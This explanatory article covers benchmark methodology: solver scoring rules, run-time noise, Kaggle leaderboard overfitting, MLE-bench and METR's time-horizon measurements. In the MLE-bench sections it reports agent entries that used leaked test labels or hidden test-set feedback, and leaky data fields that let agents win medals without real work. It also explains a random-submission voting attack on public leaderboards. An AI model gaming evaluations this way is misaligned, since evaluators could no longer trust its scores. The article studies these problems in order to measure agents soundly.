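The right scoring rule depends on how the score will be used. A firm that has to solve all three problems every night should buy P, which has the lowest total time. Someone choosing a solver for future problems of unknown size has more reason to compare ratios of solve times, and some reason to ignore differences of a fraction of a second.

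With a time limit, the organiser must also decide how to score runs that don't finish. Suppose the limit is 1,800 seconds. Q and R both fail on the hard instance, and a common convention records each failure as 1,800 seconds. R's arithmetic mean is now 617 seconds and Q's is 667, so R ranks ahead of Q even though it would need 400 seconds more than Q to solve the hard instance. Leaving failures out would be much worse, because R would average 26 seconds over the two instances it solved and beat P only because it failed on the hard one. Competitions for satisfiability solvers commonly count a failure as twice the limit, which penalises failures more heavily, but the factor of two is arbitrary. Mittelmann prints the number of solved instances under each mean, which at least shows how much of the average depends on the time limit.

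Such a reversal has occurred on the MIPfeas benchmark, which scores solvers by the primal integral rather than by how long they take to prove optimality. The primal integral is the average, over a ten-minute run, of the relative gap between the best solution so far and the best known one. The gap counts as 2 until the solver finds a solution. A solver that finds a solution with a 1% gap after 10 seconds and never improves it scores 0.043, while one that finds the same solution after 590 seconds scores 1.97. The primal integral therefore rewards finding good solutions early, whereas a final score ignores when the solution was found. In a test of long unattended work, the primal integral would often favor an agent that starts quickly over one that ends with a better solution.

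In the March 2026 results, where lower scores are better, cuOpt, an NVIDIA solver running on an H100 graphics processor, beat the open-source solver HiGHS by arithmetic mean, 0.259 to 0.359. But HiGHS won by shifted geometric mean, 0.057 to 0.065. Failures explain most of the disagreement. HiGHS found no solution on 21 instances and cuOpt on 8. Each failure scores 2 points, so the 13 additional failures add 0.11 to HiGHS's arithmetic mean, slightly more than the difference between the two solvers. The geometric mean gives such extreme values much less influence.

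### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré (2001), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed plotting a curve for each solver instead of computing an average. Take solver i's time on instance j and divide it by the time of the fastest solver on that instance. This gives a ratio rᵢⱼ, which is infinite if solver i fails. The solver's profile is then

pᵢ(f) = (number of instances with rᵢⱼ ≤ f) / (number of instances)

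At f = 1, the curve shows the share of instances on which the solver was fastest, and at f = 2, the share on which it took at most twice the best time. At large f, it shows the share that the solver solved at all. Drawing the curve doesn't require choosing a shift or assigning a time to failures.

Performance profiles are easy to misread when they compare more than two solvers. *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (Gould and Scott, 2016) gives an example with five problems. Solver A takes 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2 seconds, B takes 1.5, 1.2, 4, 5 and 5, and C takes 1, 2, 2, 20 and 20. C is within twice the best time on three problems and B on only two, so C's curve is above B's at f = 2. Without A, B is within twice the best time on all five problems and C is still within it on three. B moves from last to first at f = 2 although its times are the same, because the profile compares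 each solver with the fastest one on each problem, and A was the fastest on four of the five.

Gould and Scott found the same thing in real data on 207 least-squares problems. When they compared three solvers, mi35 had the lowest curve for factors up to 5. When they removed the leading solver, mi35 did better than the other remaining solver over the whole range up to 10.

In a performance profile, the comparison between two solvers can depend on which other solvers are included, which is awkward in a field where the leading solver may withdraw. The ratio of two solvers' shifted geometric means depends only on their own times, so Gurobi's departure did not alter the comparison between, say, HiGHS and COPT. Mittelmann avoids performance profiles because a proper comparison of N solvers would take N − 1 graphs. Ranks in a programming contest also depend on who else enters, which matters when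 AI agents are scored by rank.

### One instance, a hundred run times

The averages and the profiles both treat a solver's time on an instance as a single number, but rerunning the solver can give a very different time. Lodi and Tramontani attribute much of this variation to ties. A solver makes thousands of choices, such as which variable to split on next, by scoring the candidates and taking the best. Several candidates often have the same score, and the easiest tiebreak is to take the first one listed. Reordering the variables or constraints can put a different candidate first and change the whole search. Changing the random seed can also change the search.

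Changing the machine can also have this effect, because processors and compilers round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny rounding difference can create or break a tie. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) adds that a relaxed problem may have several equally good answers, each leading the solver to consider different splits.

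A solver's running time can vary greatly with the machine and the ordering of the instance. CPLEX solved a sports-scheduling instance called 10teams in 0.41 seconds on a Linux machine, without branching. On a machine with another operating system, the same version explored 1,426 branches and took 41 seconds. When each of 67 instances was reordered 100 times for MIPLIB 2010, the slowest run took between 1.29 and 915 times as long as the fastest, depending on the instance. Adding processors can also slow a solver down. In Mittelmann's tests of October 2007, CPLEX solved one instance in 67 seconds on one Intel processor and 245 seconds on four.

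Reordering an instance's constraints can change which solver wins a single-run comparison. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) reports five runs of the open-source solver SCIP on one instance, each with the constraints in a different order. The runs took 22, 27, 31, 56 and 100 seconds. A solver that always took 40 seconds would lose to SCIP in three of the five comparisons, although SCIP's average is 47 seconds.

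*When Solvers Get Moody* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurements of run-time variation, from 100 runs of SCIP on each of 1,009 MIPLIB instances with a four-hour limit. Run times were almost perfectly stable on many instances but varied enormously on a minority. On one instance, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 reached the four-hour limit. Neither an instance's size nor its average run time reliably predicted how much its run times would vary.

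Keeping the fastest of several runs can make this noise look like an improvement. Mittelmann once ran Gurobi and CPLEX on 87 instances with their default seeds, then with five other seeds, and kept the best of the five. Lodi and Tramontani report that Gurobi's geometric mean fell from 43.7 to 30.1 seconds and CPLEX's from 50.6 to 29.9. CPLEX was now ahead, though neither program had improved. This is best-of-N again, and Johnson would count the time of all five runs. Slides by FICO (2018) recommend a version of it as "a poor man's parallelization", in which several reordered copies of a problem start at once and all stop when the first one finishes.

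Noise can also bias a benchmark when its instances are chosen by a solver's past performance. Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci selected 38 instances on which CPLEX had needed more than 100 seconds and 10,000 branches. To each they added a constraint that is always true, that a sum of non-negative variables is at least −1, with the variables in a random order. They made nine versions this way, and CPLEX became faster in eight of them, by 8% to 25%. The speedup came from the selection, because they had picked instances partly for CPLEX's bad luck on the first run, and almost any change amounted to a new random draw. Someone who builds a benchmark from tasks that an AI model failed once will see the same kind of improvement on a rerun.

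The usual remedies for noise are more seeds or more instances. Gurobi advises customers never to compare two alternatives on a single run each, and to repeat runs with new seeds when they have few instances of a model. In MIPfeas, GAMS ran each solver only once per instance because computing time was limited, and relied on the 233 instances to average out random variation. This is a reasonable way to detect large differences between solvers, but it is unsafe for small ones.

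Mittelmann's tables contain a puzzling result. He shuffles the rows and columns of the MIPLIB instances before testing. In October 2025, with a shuffle that had been in use for some time, OptVerse averaged 117 seconds and COPT 133. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, Mittelmann (2026) reports a rerun with a new shuffle, in which OptVerse averaged 173 seconds and COPT 101. Suppose a new shuffle typically doubles or halves each solver's time on an instance, independently of the others. Over 240 instances, the ratio of the two averages would then typically move by about 6%. The ratio of OptVerse's average to COPT's nearly doubled, so luck is a poor explanation. OptVerse may have adapted to the old ordering, but the solver versions may also have differed between the two tables, which could account for the reversal. As a simple precaution against adapting to one ordering, FICO's slides suggest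 that developers change the seeds they use for internal benchmarking after every release.

### Repeating a run and reproducing a conclusion

Good records remove some of this uncertainty. In *Good Laboratory Practice for Optimization Research* (2016), Graham Kendall and colleagues argued that optimization needed agreed standards like those that laboratories follow in safety testing, and proposed a set. Repeating a solver benchmark run requires the exact instance file (including the order of its rows and columns), the solver version and settings, the seed, the machine, the number of threads and the time limit. Recomputing the ranking also requires every individual run time and the rule for failures. *MIPLIB 2010* was the first edition to include scripts for running the tests in a fixed way and a program that checks the solutions. GAMS publishes its scripts, instances and logs, except those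 of the commercial solvers' runs.

A change in score can reflect changes in the test setup as well as in the solver. Between March and April 2026, cuOpt's shifted geometric mean in MIPfeas fell from 0.089 to 0.043 on the same model of graphics processor, so the improvement came from the new software. Its best published figure fell from 0.065 to 0.038 over the same month, but GAMS had also replaced the H100 with a newer processor, so those two figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the software. In October GAMS moved all the solvers to one type of machine, and in November it stopped fixing the number of threads. These changes are defensible, but each makes the new table harder to compare with the old one.

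A complete record lets someone repeat a run, but repeating a run doesn't show that its conclusion can be reproduced. *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), by Manuel López-Ibáñez, Jürgen Branke and Luís Paquete, distinguishes an exact repetition from a rerun with new random seeds, a fresh implementation by someone else, and a test on other problems or settings. A finding can hold up under exact repetition and still fail the other three tests. In 2023, almost thirty years after Hooker's complaint, participants in a seminar on benchmarking heuristics at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, were still discussing what to do about "horse racing papers".

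A solver's running time can be reproducible without being typical. On one of the MIPLIB instances that Adegbindin and colleagues tested, which nobody had reported solving before, 98 of 100 SCIP runs failed and two proved an optimal solution, one of them in 123 seconds. One successful run is enough to settle the instance, provided the proof is numerically sound. Rerunning SCIP with the same seed on the same kind of machine should also take 123 seconds again. But it would be wrong to conclude that SCIP solves this instance in two minutes, because nearly all the runs failed.

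An experiment with an AI agent may be impossible to repeat exactly, because the company that hosts the model may change or retire it, and identical requests may not produce identical answers. Another group can still run the agent many times and check whether a reported advantage reappears, as long as the original paper gives the spread of its results and not only the best one.

Gurobi took its figures for the 2018 claim from Mittelmann's log files, so anyone with those files and the list of 99 instances could presumably have reproduced the figures exactly. However, the results on the other 141 instances contradicted the company's conclusion.

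## Kaggle competitions and MLE-bench: what hidden test sets protect against

Gurobi could pick its 99 instances because it had already seen every solver's results on all 240. Kaggle, a platform that has hosted machine-learning competitions since 2010, withholds the decisive results until a competition is over. Contestants receive a training set of examples with the right answers and a test set without them, and submit predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle splits the test set into two parts without revealing which examples belong to which. In Dogs vs. Cats, one of the competitions studied in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), the public leaderboard was based on 3,750 photos, and contestants could consult it throughout. The private leaderboard, based on the other 8,751, appeared only at the end and decided the winner.

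The public score is a provisional score, like AtCoder's, and contestants can overfit to the 3,750 photos behind it.

### What a thousand submissions can reveal

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, asked how far a public score can drift from a submission's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source. Let n be the number of public test cases and k the number of submissions. If contestants fix all their submissions before seeing any score, the probability that at least one public score is off by more than ε is at most

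2k · e^(−2ε²n)

For n = 10,000 and a single submission, this gives an error below 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. For 1,000 submissions, it gives 2.3 points. The error grows like √(log k / n), so it less than doubles with a thousand times as many submissions.

The calculation fails once a contestant uses earlier scores to choose later submissions. Suppose a contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, "cat" or "dog", for 10,000 public photos. Each list has a true accuracy of 50%, and its public score typically differs from that by half a percentage point. The luckiest list scores about 51.6%, well within the bound. But the contestant can then reverse every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, which brings the average public score to about 50.4%, and take a majority vote of all 1,000 lists on each photo. The vote combines these small advantages, so the resulting list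 scores about 60% on the public leaderboard but is still no better than chance on new photos.

Only the last submission depended on any feedback. With 4,000 random lists the vote would score about 69%, because this kind of error grows like √(k/n). For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000 that expression equals 0.32, or 32 points, but the vote gains only 10 because the formula leaves out a constant factor. Kaggle often allows only five submissions a day, which slows the attack but doesn't remove the weakness, since a contestant with one account could still submit the first 1,000 lists in 200 days.

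### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the submission beats the contestant's displayed best by more than that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of half a point, a contestant at 80.0% who submits something that scores 80.3% still sees 80.0%, while a submission that scores 80.9% moves the display to 81.0%. The random guesser learns almost nothing from this leaderboard, because most of the 1,000 lists leave the display unchanged and the contestant can't tell which to reverse.

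The proof counts the possible histories of feedback. If the displayed score must rise by at least half a point each time it changes, it can change at most about 200 times, however many submissions there are, so a contestant can see relatively few different sequences of scores. Blum and Hardt list every submission the contestant might make in response to any of these sequences, and apply the bound for submissions fixed in advance to the whole list. With high probability, the displayed score then stays within roughly (log k / n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the contestant's best submission so far. This holds for any strategy and any number of submissions.

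The table gives all three expressions for 10,000 test cases, in percentage points and without constant factors.

| Submissions | Fixed in advance, √(log k / n) | Dependent on feedback, √(k/n) | Ladder, (log k / n)^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 10 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 32 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 100 | 9.7 |

An error of nearly 9 points is too large to separate good contestants, who may differ by a tenth of a point. The margin in the theorem is also about as large as the error, so a leaderboard that used it would ignore most real progress. The theorem does establish that the error barely grows with more submissions. For practical use, Blum and Hardt designed a version that sets its own margin by checking whether an improvement is statistically significant. An attack meant to inflate scores as much as possible biased this version only slightly, while the accuracy of Kaggle's ordinary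 leaderboard fell rapidly. On the real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly.

The Ladder does not give an accurate score to a submission that doesn't improve, and it assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten copies of an AI agent that pool their scores would pose the same problem.

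### Little overfitting in 120 competitions

The real submissions in Blum and Hardt's experiment showed little overfitting even on the ordinary leaderboard. To check whether this was typical, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private scores of every submission in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions and one of five common scoring rules. Contestants had no feedback from the private part of the test set, so consistently higher public scores are a sign of overfitting.

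They found very little overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but their test sets were either very small or not split at random by the organisers. One had 90 public examples, and another had brain recordings from seven people.

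Overfitting in the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge was far below the theoretical worst case. The competition drew k = 24,532 submissions, scored on n = 59,657 public test cases. The worst-case estimate of overfitting, √(k/n), is 64 points for contestants who use their scores to choose later submissions. The estimate for contestants who ignore their scores, √(log k / n), is 1.3 points. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, public scores were about 1 point too high.

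There was still some overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how likely each gap would be if the public and private parts were a fresh random split. In the four largest accuracy competitions, the highest-scoring submissions had the most improbable gaps, as expected if contestants had adapted slightly to the public part. The calculation exaggerates the evidence because it treats submissions as independent, though many came from the same standard software. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

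Several theoretical papers offer explanations. Horia Mania and colleagues pointed out that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models disagree on only 2% of 10,000 cases, luck typically shifts the difference between their scores by at most 0.14 points, compared with up to 0.5 points for either score alone. A thousand similar models therefore have far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed that overfitting is harder when each case has many possible answers, because a random guess then reveals less about the right one. Tijana Zrnic and Hardt studied contestants whose responses to feedback are less damaging than the worst case. Contestants usually raise their public scores by building better models rather than by submitting random guesses.

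Hardt, who co-wrote the Kaggle study, returned to the question in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers should have locked their test sets away, according to statistical theory, but they put them on the internet, where popular ones got millions of downloads. Yet the ranking of image-recognition models on ImageNet largely held on other datasets, including one that researchers had designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible. The accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are reliable mainly for ranking models. This clarifies how benchmarks have succeeded but doesn't fully explain why, and Hardt thinks researchers got by without a proper theory mostly through luck.

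All of this evidence comes from people who trained models for one task at a time. An agent can make many more attempts than a human contestant, and it may exploit feedback that a person would ignore.

### Seventy-five competitions for agents

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 finished Kaggle competitions, which OpenAI researchers chose from 586, on subjects from whale calls to essay marking. They estimate that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of them, excluding model training time, and would need more than ten hours for 15. In the standard setup, an agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor for each competition, and submits a file of predictions.

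The agent can check its file's format as often as it likes but receives no score, which is stricter than Kaggle's own rules. Because the agent never sees a score from the hidden test set, it can't adapt to it, so the √(k/n) problem doesn't apply there. The problem still applies within the run, because the agent has to set aside some of its training data to compare its own models and can overfit to that data.

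*OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead returns a held-out score after each step on 20 Kaggle tasks. After 20 steps, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better on 18 of the 20 tasks when it could see its earlier attempts than when it made independent ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode did so on only 11. Twenty steps leave little room for overfitting to the held-out score, but the same design would be risky for an agent that submits for days.

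Each Kaggle competition has its own scoring rule, so Chan and colleagues could not average the raw scores. They compared each agent's score with the final private leaderboard and awarded any medal that score would have earned a human contestant. Bronze or better goes to the top 10% in competitions with at least 1,000 teams, the top 100 in those with 250 to 999, and the top 40% in smaller ones. The main result is the share of attempts that win any medal.

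Counting medals turns a score-maximization task into a pass/fail one. In a competition with 2,000 teams, an agent that improves from 1,900th place to 201st still has no medal. At 200th place it has one, and finishing first would not raise its medal rate any further. The medal rate does have one advantage over the performance profiles of Dolan and Moré: a new agent can't change the comparison between two others, because the human leaderboard is fixed. But a very small difference in score can decide whether an agent gets a medal. According to the maintainers' code repository, *MLE-Bench*, the top and median scores are almost the same in three of the competitions.

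Kaggle often keeps its test answers private even after a competition ends, so Chan and colleagues typically held out 10% of the public training data as a new test set. They checked that the sample submission supplied with each competition scored about the same on the old and new sets. The agent therefore trains on somewhat less data than the human contestants had, and its score on the new test set has to clear a threshold set by human scores on the original. Hardt found that absolute scores transfer poorly between datasets, although the problem is much smaller for two random samples from the same source than for two separately built datasets.

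Some of the new test sets are tiny. For a competition on kidney images, Chan and colleagues had eight labelled images and used three for the test. According to the repository, the new split for a speech-recognition competition does not keep the test speakers out of the training set, so a model may benefit from having trained on the same voices.

### From 17% to 61%

In October 2024 the best result came from o1-preview, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, which won medals in 16.9% of attempts. Its harness, AIDE, was built for Kaggle competitions and kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses, whose runs often ended early, sometimes within minutes.

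GPT-4o gained more from repeated attempts than from a longer one. Its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when Chan and colleagues gave it 100 hours, and to 17.0% when they gave it six separate 24-hour attempts and counted a medal in any of them. The separate attempts had an advantage because they totalled 144 hours and because the grader, which has the hidden answers, identified any that won a medal. In the 100-hour run, AIDE had to choose which solution to submit without those answers. It did not always choose the best one, and the number of medals sometimes fell as the run went on.

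These results are now a historical baseline. On a version of the official leaderboard with entries up to mid-February 2026, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, each had a medal rate of 61.33%. LoongFlow, at 62.66% (one more medal in 75 competitions), and Disarray, at 77.78%, scored higher, but the maintainers marked both "Known Leakage".

The leakage column marks entries whose developers report using leaked test labels. It misses teams that used them without reporting it, and the code of many entries is not public. According to *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), the maintainers disqualified Disarray for test-set feedback and paused new submissions in April. When an agent receives feedback from the hidden test set, that set works like a public leaderboard without the limit of five submissions a day.

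The same post, a request to add a system called Orze to the leaderboard, shows how the choice of tasks can change a score. Orze won 20 medals on 22 tasks, supposedly the low-complexity set known as Lite. But warlockee left out the taxi-fare competition, for which the grader had returned no medal, and counted Spaceship Titanic, which is not on the official Lite list. On the official 22, Orze has 19 medals, or 86.4%. That is still a high score, but it comes from a single run, and the maintainers advise averaging at least three.

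Some leaks are in the competition files. In one task, the agent must predict whether a stranger on the internet will respond to a request for free pizza, and the data include a field for the giver's username, which gives away the answer. The repository lists three other competitions with files that leak labels or make a perfect or near-perfect score trivial. An agent that notices such a field can win gold without doing any useful machine learning, and the maintainers may struggle to decide whether it cheated or just read the data carefully. These four competitions account for at most 5.3 points, so the leaks alone can't explain the rise since 2024. The maintainers have postponed fixes to a second version of the benchmark, because changing the tasks now would invalidate the existing leaderboard.

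The entries also differ in running time, from 12 to 36 hours. *Praxist* (2026), which describes another agent system, reports its own runs on all 75 tasks but does not compare them with the public leaderboard, whose entries follow different conventions.

### Choosing which answer to submit

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, October 2026) gives better evidence because it compares several harnesses on 30 MLE-bench tasks with the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. The paper's own harness, Malena, keeps one coding agent working in a single session and sends it a short prompt to continue whenever it stops. With the strongest models tested, Malena matched or beat four much more elaborate systems, including MLEvolve. A good part of the difference between leaderboard entries may therefore come from the models.

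They also compared best-of-N with three other strategies for using the 24 hours, each of which built on earlier solutions in a different way. No strategy was statistically significantly better than another. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6. Best-of-N started well and then slowed down. Malena won significantly more medals than all four, which is some evidence that one continuous session works better, though Malena also had different tools and more freedom to plan its work.

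In a further test on 14 tasks, Brilliantov and colleagues gave Malena helpers or ran three copies of it on the same machine. They scored both the submission that did best on the agents' own validation data and the one that did best on the hidden test set. The percentile is the share of human entries that scored worse.

| Setup | Percentile, agents' choice | Percentile, best submission | Medal rate, agents' choice | Medal rate, best submission |
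|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent with helpers | 63.6 | 67.4 | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three separate agents | 67.8 | 71.8 | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents exchanging messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 33.3% | 53.0% |

Three separate agents have a higher percentile than one agent but a lower medal rate. The differences are within the noise, but they show that the medal threshold can reverse a ranking. Helpers lower the percentile by 2.9 points and the medal rate by 10.5 points, so the threshold can also magnify a small change.

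The agents that exchanged messages produced submissions good enough for medals 53% of the time, but choosing by validation score yielded a medal-winning submission only 33% of the time. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because whichever of many submissions scores best on the hidden test set does so partly by luck. But the gap was much smaller for one agent, and Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that reusing the same validation procedure throughout a session makes its scores more comparable. Hiding the test set forces the agent to choose well among its submissions, which is a real part of the work that it could skip if it selected by hidden score, as in the last column.

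### What is still hidden

The rules, forums and winning write-ups of the MLE-bench competitions are public, and a language model may well have read them in training. The labels are often public too, because most of the new test sets come from training data that Kaggle lets contestants download. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could continue Kaggle's well-known Titanic dataset for several rows when given the first few. MLE-bench forbids agents to write predictions from memory or look up solutions online, and a program checks their logs for violations. Another program compares their code with 50 public notebooks for each competition and flags similarity above 60%. It flagged none of the medal-winning submissions. This is good evidence against copied code, but the program wouldn't flag an agent that remembered which type of model won and wrote new code around it.

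To look for this subtler help, Chan and colleagues measured how predictable each competition page and its five most popular discussion posts were to GPT-4o's base model. Text tends to be more predictable to a model that saw it in training. They found no correlation between this predictability and how well the model did on the competition. They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove Kaggle's name and other clues. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

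The second result is weaker than it looks. The standard errors are 0.6 and 1.0, so the data are compatible with a loss of more than 2 points, about a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The rewriting also left the data unchanged, so a model could still recognise a competition from its column names or images. Both experiments tested a model that won few medals anyway. Chan and colleagues do not claim that their results will hold for later models, which may have been trained on more of the write-ups and may be better at using them. Imajuku and colleagues checked separately for contamination in AtCoder's contests.

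Old competitions also become easier over time, even for an agent that hasn't memorised their solutions. A contestant in 2013 had to recognise whale calls with the methods of that year, while an agent can start from a far better pretrained model. A medal therefore doesn't show that the agent would have beaten the same people with the same tools.

Hardt compares this problem to an exam for which one student has prepared more than another. A worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt recommends training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. That could make the ranking fairer, but it would also make every model more familiar with the task, so the results wouldn't show how an agent handles a new problem. Chan and colleagues suggest adding new Kaggle competitions regularly. A model trained before a competition opened can't have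 read its winning solutions, provided the agent has no internet access during the run.

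## METR's RE-Bench and time-horizon suite: scored and pass/fail measurement compared

METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, scores each attempt and has no pass mark. METR later reused these tasks in its time-horizon measurements, which count each attempt only as a success or a failure, much as MLE-bench turns scores into medals. Because the tasks are the same, comparing the two sets of results shows fairly directly what a pass mark adds and loses.

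### Seven tasks and 71 human attempts

*RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) introduces the benchmark and reports data from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists the seven tasks and their scoring rules.

| Task | What the contestant does | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speeds up a training script without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the running time |
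| Optimize a Kernel | Writes fast graphics-processor code for a running total | Logarithm of the running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repairs a language model with scrambled word representations | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Loss at those settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Builds a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) |
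| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turns a small, old language model into a chatbot | Share of comparisons won, with another model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems | Share solved of 175 held-out problems |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A drop in loss from 3.5 to 2.5 improves log(loss − 1.5) by as much as a drop from 2.5 to 2.0, because each halves the distance to 1.5. The formula assumes that loss will always stay above 1.5. Scores on the chatbot and programming tasks can't exceed 100%, so RE-Bench's tasks are not all open-ended in the same way.

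Wijk and colleagues combined the tasks by rescaling each raw score so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. If a starting script takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 10, a script that takes 32 seconds scores about 0.5 and one that takes 1 second scores 2. An even faster script would score higher on RE-Bench, but *AutoLab*'s scale is capped, and the one-second script would already have the maximum score there.

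### Splitting a time budget

Wijk and colleagues compared human experts and AI agents given the same total time per task. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents used models from 2024, and later models have done far better on the same tasks.

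The comparison depends on how an agent uses its time budget. It can use eight hours for one run or for sixteen half-hour runs, of which only the best counts. Wijk and colleagues allowed such best-of-N splits, so an agent's score could rise with its budget even though no run built on an earlier one.

The experts' 32-hour score is also a best-of-N result, because it combines separate eight-hour attempts. It doesn't show what one person would achieve by working for 32 hours. The first eight hours are better evidence that people benefited from sustained work, because they caught up with the agents during unbroken attempts. They probably started behind partly because a person needs time to read unfamiliar code and get a first experiment running.

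Who picks the best run also matters. An agent working on the kernel task can time each of its programs and keep the fastest, but it can't check its answer this way on the scaling-law task, because the rules forbid training runs anywhere near the size of the one it has to predict. An examiner who kept the best of sixteen predictions would be making a choice the agent could not have made itself. The same problem arose on MLE-bench, where agents often failed to submit their best model.

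### From a score to a pass

METR wanted a measure that could compare models as far apart as GPT-2 from 2019 and the agents of 2025. RE-Bench can't do this because weak models score nothing on it. Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench's seven tasks with 97 from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and 66 other tasks that take at most 30 seconds. They hired professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length.

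METR also needed to know whether each agent run had succeeded, so it set a threshold for every task with a continuous score. On HCAST, this was the same target that the human testers had tried to reach. In one eight-hour task, for example, the target is a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

RE-Bench had no target scores, because METR had asked the experts to score as high as they could in eight hours. Kwa and colleagues therefore treated each task as eight hours long and set the passing threshold at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. Because the threshold is an average of the experts' own scores, some of them fell short of it. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold.

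The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 27% |
| o3 | 65% | 40% |

GPT-4o's success rate of zero could mean that its programs never ran or that they regularly came close to the human average, and only the raw scores would show which. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench, although it did better on HCAST. With about eight runs on each of seven tasks, the RE-Bench difference is roughly four runs and may well be noise.

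A year later, the pass mark had become too easy. METR (2026), an analysis of METR's own modelling assumptions, gives two Anthropic models' success rates on the five RE-Bench tasks still in the suite. Claude Opus 4.5 passed one task every time and the other four in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs. Its successor, Opus 4.6, passed three of those four every time and the remaining one in 86% of runs. A model that did even better on Fix Embedding would have a lower loss and a better raw score, but its success rate would stay at 100%.

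Success rates have an advantage over best-of-N scores because they include every run. Extra attempts make a success rate more precise without raising it.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from the continuous scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was nearly two hours, compared with just under one hour with pass/fail thresholds. They thought the continuous version made better use of the RE-Bench data but made recent models look better than they were. An agent that scores 0.6 on every run of a task with a threshold of 0.8 never succeeds, yet the continuous version treats it like an agent that succeeds 60% of the time.

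A scored task could supply several thresholds instead of one. If experts averaged 0.3 after two hours, 0.6 after four and 0.8 after eight, an agent's score could be converted into the time experts usually take to reach it, which would preserve the detail in the scores. But the human data would end at eight hours, so converting a score of 1.5 would require data from experts who had worked on the task for much longer.

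### Reading a time-horizon curve

METR fits a curve to each model's results that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half. METR estimated h at 12 hours for Opus 4.6. With β at 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the curve gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 82% on a one-hour task, 56% on an eight-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is h · (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours, so a model with a 12-hour horizon would still often fail at tasks that take people a morning.

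A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's time horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

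The hours on this scale measure how long tasks take people. METR explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because agents often write the code in one go where a person would revise it. So a 12-hour horizon isn't evidence that a model can work productively for 12 hours, or that it did much revising. METR tries to choose tasks that require a connected series of steps. It wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault.

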